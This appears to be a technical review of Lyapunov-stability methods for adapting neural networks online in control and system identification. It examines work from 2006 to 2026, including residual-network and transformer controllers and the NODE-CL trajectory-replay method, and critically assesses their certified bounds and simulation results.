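The remainder acts like the disturbance v in a noisy target, except that its bound grows with the square of the weight error. A designer therefore cannot choose a wide enough dead zone in advance. If ‖φ‖ never exceeds G, the last term is at most ½αcG‖θ̃‖³.

Varied data can outweigh this term when the weight error is small. If (θ̃ᵀφ)², averaged over a short window, is at least a‖θ̃‖², then V falls on average as long as ‖θ̃‖ is below roughly 2a/(cG). The result is local because it covers only learners that start within this distance of θ*. With c = 1, the distance is about 1 when the gradients alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1), but about 0.002 when they alternate between (1, 1) and (1, 0.9).

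Projection and leakage together remove the need for good initial weights. Projection keeps the weights in a ball of radius M that contains θ*, so the weight error never exceeds D = 2M and the harmful remainder is at most ½αcGD‖θ̃‖². A leak of rate σ contributes −σ‖θ̃‖² + σθ̃ᵀθ*. If σ > ½αcGD, the leak's quadratic term exceeds the remainder in magnitude, and the weight error is ultimately bounded for any initial weights in the ball, whether or not the data vary.

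For a linear model, c is zero and any leak is enough, but for a network the leak must be about as strong as the learning update. To first order, the update pulls the weights towards θ* at a rate of at most αG² per unit of weight error, so the required leak is at least cM/G times the strongest pull. In a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, only the output biases have a nonzero gradient when all the weights are zero, and that gradient has length 1. Since the gradient changes by at most c per unit of distance, G is at most 1 + cM, so cM/G is close to 1 or higher when M is large. A leak as strong as the pull stops the weights about halfway between zero and θ*, even in the direction that the data cover best. The resulting bound on ‖θ̃‖ is also above ‖θ*‖, the error of a learner whose weights stay at zero.

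### From one hidden layer to transformers

An early paper, *A New Adaptive Backpropagation Algorithm Based on Lyapunov Stability Theory* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2006), builds V from the output error of a network with one hidden layer and leaves out the weight error. At every step, the algorithm adjusts the output weights and then the inner weights so that V decreases. A parameter above 1, set to 1.2 in the simulations, controls how fast the error shrinks. The update divides by the inputs and the hidden activations, so the algorithm adds small constants to avoid division by zero. With these constants, the error converges to a small region around zero instead of to zero.

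As in the radial-basis method of Seng and colleagues, V measures the error that remains after the weights have adjusted to the current target. In one simulated noise filter, the new algorithm followed the target closely, while ordinary backpropagation, normalized LMS and RLS did poorly. This does not show that the new algorithm predicts better.

Control engineers kept the weight error in V. If the tracking error follows the oven's equation, a network that learns in every layer gives

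de/dt = −ke + θ̃ᵀφ + R.

The oven's update cancels the first-order term in the derivative of the combined V, leaving dV/dt = −ke² + eR, so V is sure to fall only while |e| > |R|/k. In the 1990s, Lewis and others used the same approach to adapt both layers of networks with one hidden layer. In 1996, Lewis, Yesildirek and Liu published a robot controller that adds correction terms to backpropagation and guarantees that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded.

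*Lyapunov-Based Deep Residual Neural Network (ResNet) Adaptive Control* (Patil, Le and colleagues, 2024) explains why Lyapunov-based update laws for deeper networks took longer to develop. An inner layer's weights act through all the layers after it, so the error depends on products of unknown weight errors. Some researchers therefore adapted only the output layer online and retrained the inner layers periodically on stored data. Others allowed any inner-layer update within certain limits, but the limits didn't determine which update to choose. In 2022, Patil, Le, Greene and Dixon expanded the network one layer at a time and designed each layer's update to cancel the cross terms from its expansion. This was the first update law derived by Lyapunov's method for every layer of a fully connected deep network.

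The 2024 paper extended the method to residual networks, in which a shortcut adds the input of each block of layers to its output. The update is again the gradient times the tracking error. For an early block, the gradient contains a factor of I + Ξ for every later block, where Ξ is the slope of that block without its shortcut. If ten later blocks each have a slope of 0.1, the signal that reaches the early weights is 2.6 times its original size. Without shortcuts, it would be 10⁻¹⁰ times its original size, and the early weights would barely change. Shortcuts do not help when the slopes are large, since ten slopes of 2 multiply the signal by 1,024 without shortcuts and by about 59,000 with them.

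Patil and colleagues prove that the tracking error converges to zero, although the network fits the unknown forces only approximately. A controller, unlike a predictor, can achieve this by applying enough force to overcome whatever the network misses. The team also reports 64% better tracking and function approximation than with a fully connected network. For this figure, they ran 10,000 simulations with random starting weights and compared the best run of each architecture. An aircraft gets one set of starting weights, so the typical run would matter more.

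Other versions followed quickly:

- Akbari, Griffis and colleagues (2023), in *Lyapunov-Based Dropout Deep Neural Network (Lb-DDNN) Controller*, randomly switched off weights during adaptation. In simulation this cut the tracking error by 38% and the function approximation error by 54%.
- Akbari, Nino and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, covered machines with random forces. The tracking error is then uniformly ultimately bounded in probability, which allows a small chance that it leaves the bound.
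- *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2025) adapts a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It proves a probabilistic bound on both tracking and parameter errors, and includes an experiment with a quadrotor.

Researchers also derived laws for long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which carry an internal memory from step to step. *Simultaneous Online System Identification and Control* (2023) points out that the residual and LSTM laws use only the tracking error and mainly serve to make it converge, which does not require a good model of the machine.

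### An estimator that can ignore its network

Elkins and Fahimi (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Techniques for Online Adaptation of Deep Neural Networks in Dynamical Systems*, aimed to improve the predictions themselves. They trained a network on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, and then ran it on a version with one constant changed from 1 to 1.5. The network had layers of 8, 16, 8 and 1 neurons, with 313 weights in total, and predicted the rate of change of one of the system's two variables. Only the nine weights of the last layer adapted online. On the changed system, the predictions were visibly wrong without adaptation but converged to near the true values with it.

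The error equation shows how the method achieves this. The network's output moves because its inputs change and because its weights change. The update computes the movement due to the inputs and cancels it, then moves the output towards the target:

dŷ/dt = k₁√|e| · sign(e) + z, dz/dt = k₂ · sign(e).

The network no longer appears in these equations, so a network with random weights, or a single adjustable number without a network, would follow the target equally well. The small error therefore shows that the algorithm tracks a measured signal, but not that the last layer learned the new system. Freezing the weights after adaptation and predicting a new trajectory could test this, much as Gilra and Gerstner tested their spiking network with its feedback switched off.

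Elkins and Fahimi prove that the error reaches zero in finite time if the gains are large enough. The gain k₂ must be at least as large as the target's second derivative, which is about 13.5 at the turning points of the oscillation, but the simulation used k₂ = 1. The error still stayed small because k₁ was 50. With that gain, a target moving at 5 units per second leaves an error of only about 0.01.

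If the learner knows the rate of change of the inputs only roughly, the cancellation is imperfect and the error is ultimately bounded. The part left uncancelled is at most the error in that rate times the steepest slope of the network. Elkins and Fahimi therefore limited the slope during training, and the error was smaller in the simulation. This bound would be zero for a network whose output does not depend on its inputs.

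### Replaying stored data through all layers

*System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (Hart, Patil and colleagues, 2025) combines the all-layer law with concurrent learning, which replays stored examples. Its theorem for plain prediction bounds the weight error if the stored data are varied enough relative to the squared initial weight error. This is the earlier local result with a leak and projection added.

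Stored examples that cover all directions in a linear model always will, but in a network their gradients depend on the current weights, so that coverage can disappear as the weights change. Hart and colleagues assume that the smallest eigenvalue of the stored sum stays above a positive threshold from some time on. In their simulations with a circular path, they report only that it exceeded the threshold at least once. With the other path, it never did for one of their two algorithms, which still beat the baseline.

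They also give a sufficient condition for the ideal weights to be unique, which is that the stored gradients cover every direction at every weight setting in the search region. This condition cannot hold, because the region has to include the all-zero setting, where the gradients for the inner layers are zero. A local version, which requires coverage only at θ*, avoids this problem.

The simulations lasted 100 seconds and used tanh networks with four layers and two neurons. The baseline was the 2022 all-layer law without replay. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the estimated forces.

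| Path and system | Baseline | Replay, first algorithm | Replay, second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, system 1 | 1.56 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Circle, system 2 | 1.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Sine, system 1 | 1.74 | 0.62 | 1.04 |
| Sine, system 2 | 1.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

These are improvements of 40.5% to 73.6%. The tracking error improved by at most 1.5%, so the baseline followed its path almost as well with a much worse model. At random test points off the path, the baseline's error on system 1 was about 1.5, while the forces are typically only about 0.7 in size. A model that always predicted zero would have done better. Replay reduced the error to between 0.35 and 0.43 after training on the circle, which is better than predicting zero but still about half the size of the forces.

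### NODE-CL: comparing whole trajectories

Replay in control usually relies on estimated accelerations, which amplify sensor noise. Velocity readings with a noise of 0.003, taken one millisecond apart, give an acceleration that is typically off by about 4. Filtering reduces this error but adds delay.

*Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* (Patil, 2026) presents NODE-CL, a method for training a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) that does not need the acceleration. A neural ODE is a network that outputs a rate of change, which a solver integrates into a trajectory. NODE-CL stores short segments of measured motion. At each update, it runs the model from the measured start of every stored segment, using the recorded inputs and current weights, and compares the predicted trajectory with the measured one. The loss is half the squared difference, integrated over each segment and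 averaged over all segments.

The simplest case is a system that moves at a constant unknown speed, dx/dt = θ*. The model's prediction after time τ is off by θ̃τ, where θ̃ = θ* − θ is the weight error, so the loss over a segment of length T is θ̃²T³/6. Its negative gradient with respect to θ is (T³/3)θ̃. This is a positive number times the weight error, the form a Lyapunov proof needs.

In general the predicted trajectory feeds back into the model, so this form is not obvious. Even for dx/dt = θx, which is linear in θ, the prediction x(0)e^(θτ) is not. Patil's main theorem shows that the negative gradient can still be written as

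Hθ̃ + η, with ‖η‖ ≤ b₁‖θ̃‖² + b₂‖θ̃‖ + b₃.

Let W(τ) be the matrix that maps a small weight error θ̃ to the resulting trajectory error at time τ, computed with the gradients along the measured path. H is the integral of WᵀW over the segment. Then θ̃ᵀHθ̃ is the integral of ‖Wθ̃‖², which is never negative, so the term Hθ̃ never increases the weight error. In the constant-speed example, W = τ and H = T³/3.

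The perturbation η contains everything else: the remainder of the first-order expansion, the error that remains with the best weights, and the error that arises because the true gradient follows the predicted path while W follows the measured one. If some weights fit the system exactly, b₂ and b₃ are zero and only the quadratic term remains.

The update uses projection, a leak σ and a learning gain α:

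dθ/dt = proj[Γ(α(Hθ̃ + η) − σθ)].

The learner computes Hθ̃ + η as the negative gradient, without separating the two terms. The matrix Γ compensates for the size of H, which is tiny for short segments (T³/3 is about 0.00004 for T = 0.05 seconds). Γ adapts towards the inverse of a computable approximation of H, as in the Gauss–Newton method for least squares, and stays between two preset limits. When the store is full, NODE-CL uses Chowdhary and Johnson's singular-value rule to replace segments.

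With V = ½θ̃ᵀΓ⁻¹θ̃, the proof gives

dV/dt ≤ −(α − ½)θ̃ᵀHθ̃ − k‖θ̃‖² + constant

for some k > 0, under three conditions:

- **Learning gain.** α must exceed ½, because the adaptation of Γ can add up to ½θ̃ᵀHθ̃ to dV/dt. A version with a constant Γ does not need this condition.
- **Leak.** σ must exceed 2α(b₁D + b₂), plus a term for the difference between H and its computable approximation.
- **Segment length.** The predicted trajectory must stay in the region where the constants hold. Its error can grow like (e^(LT) − 1)/L, where L limits how fast nearby trajectories separate, so T must be short.

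Patil notes that one can always satisfy the leak condition for the constant-Γ version by shortening the window T. For short windows, b₁ shrinks like T³, so halving T cuts the required leak by a factor of eight. But H also shrinks like T³, so the leak remains just as strong relative to the learning signal, and the weights stop just as far short of θ*.

### How large the certified bounds are

Patil acknowledges that the bound on the weights is weak without varied data, in a remark about a related method in the paper that learns from estimated accelerations and also adapts Γ. That method's certified limit on ‖θ̃‖ is more than M√(2r), where M is the largest weight norm the designer allows and r is the ratio of the upper to the lower limit on Γ. With r = 20, the certified limit is more than 6M, which is looser than the limit from the algorithm's built-in projection, which alone keeps ‖θ̃‖ within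 2M plus a small margin. With limits on Γ of 10⁶ and 10⁻⁵, which NODE-CL used in the main tests, the same formula gives about 450,000M.

Those tests also ran far outside the certified conditions. With segments of 0.05 seconds, α = 2 and a weight limit of 60, the conditions require a leak of at least 0.03, even if the limits on the network's gradient and curvature are as small as possible, but the tests used 10⁻⁹. Patil calls the conditions sufficient but not necessary. He tuned the gains for performance and found the algorithms stable well below the certified thresholds. The stability in the experiments is therefore an empirical finding, apart from the weight limit, which projection enforces.

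Varied data improve the bound only up to a point. Because tanh(−u) = −tanh(u), a network with one hidden layer computes the same function if every weight except the output biases changes sign. If θ* is ideal, its mirror image is therefore ideal too, and both have the same length, so a penalty on large weights does not favor either. The theorem covers every start in the ball and gives the same radius around both points, so the weights must be within that radius of each. The radius must then be at least half the distance between the points, which is the length of θ* without its output biases. This limit does not apply to Hart and colleagues' theorem because it requires a start near one particular θ*.

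Patil therefore gives a second guarantee for the methods that learn from estimated accelerations, including a version with stored examples. The guarantee bounds the long-run average of θ̃ᵀΨθ̃, where Ψ is the integral of φφᵀ over the recent window. To first order, θ̃ᵀΨθ̃ is the model's squared error on the states it has just visited. In a test on a 25-weight network with known true weights, the weight error in the well-covered directions fell to 27% of its starting value, while the total weight error fell only to about 80%.

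This is the kind of guarantee a predictor needs, and it does not require varied data. But the bound includes the term σM²/(α − ½), which is large because the certified leak is large. For tanh networks with one hidden layer and weight limits of 40 or 60, the bound is at least about 45% of the one that follows from projection alone. It would be informative for a network that is nearly linear in its weights over the allowed region, since the required leak would then be small.

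### The tests on simulated machines

Patil tested NODE-CL on four simulated machines from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark. The machines were a pendulum, a pole balanced on a moving cart (cartpole), a two-link swinging arm (acrobot) and a two-joint arm that reaches for targets (reacher). Each run streamed 60 seconds of data. The score is the error of one-second forecasts from new starting states, divided by the standard deviation of the state, so always forecasting the average state would score about 1.

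The comparison included ordinary concurrent learning, which used estimated accelerations and an adaptive Γ, and the Adam optimizer, which used the same stored segments as NODE-CL. The table gives medians over five runs, first with clean measurements and then with velocity noise of 0.003.

| Method | Pendulum | Cartpole | Acrobot | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.16 | 2.08 | 1.52 | 1.71 |
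| Latest example only | 1.64 / 1.65 | 3.29 / 3.15 | 1.62 / 1.23 | 1.51 / 1.52 |
| Concurrent learning | 0.20 / 1.64 | 0.25 / 1.98 | 1.41 / 2.02 | 0.064 / 0.215 |
| Adam on stored segments | 0.18 / 0.14 | 0.31 / 0.74 | 1.00 / 2.13 | 0.077 / 0.088 |
| NODE-CL | 0.035 / 0.038 | 0.38 / 0.30 | 1.55 / 1.28 | 0.069 / 0.075 |

Noise made concurrent learning 3.3 to 8.4 times worse on the pendulum, cartpole and reacher, and NODE-CL had the lowest median error on all three. Part of this gap may come from tuning, because Patil chose the acceleration filter's settings on clean data. On the acrobot, no method did better than predicting the average state.

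Much of the resistance to noise seems to come from comparing trajectories rather than from the certified update. Adam has no stability guarantee, yet on the same segments noise barely affected it on the pendulum and the reacher. On the noisy pendulum it beat NODE-CL in three of the five runs, although its median error was higher. The certified update helped more on the cartpole, where Adam's error more than doubled with noise. NODE-CL's error there was lower with noise than without, which suggests that chance differences between runs are not small.

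In a separate test of a sliding-window version, the error rose almost fourfold when the window grew from 0.8 to 1.6 seconds, which is consistent with the theory that long windows can cause problems.

### Size, constants and hardware

The networks in these experiments are tiny. Patil's networks had one hidden layer and 73 to 162 weights in the four main tests. With a 356-weight network on a simulated six-link swimmer, every method ended up worse than the untrained model after 60 seconds. Hart and colleagues used two neurons per layer.

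Computing time grows quickly with network size. On the acrobot and the reacher, each NODE-CL update took about 16 milliseconds on one processor core. With 50 updates per second of data, plus 0.6 seconds to choose segments, NODE-CL needed about 1.4 seconds of computing for every second of motion, too slow to keep up with a real machine. Only the pendulum ran comfortably faster than real time. A better implementation would help, but the number of entries in Γ is the square of the number of weights, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries.

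The constants in the conditions are another obstacle, because they are worst cases over every state and weight setting in the allowed region, and nobody can compute them tightly for a deep network. In the 25-weight test, Patil measured a perturbation of 0.42 where the formula's bound was 5.2. The bound was 12 times the measured value even in a network small enough to examine fully, and the leak condition then multiplies it by the largest possible weight error. Hart and colleagues call their exact test for unique ideal weights hard to verify, since it depends on the unknown approximation error and on second derivatives that often take too much computation.

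There is less evidence from hardware than from simulation. The adaptive transformer flew on a quadrotor. O'Connell and colleagues' Neural-Fly (2022), built for flight in strong winds, learns its features offline and adapts only their linear combination online, so it belongs to the linear case. The results above for residual networks, dropout, replay through all layers and NODE-CL all come from simulations, in which the researchers could choose the noise, starting weights and run length.
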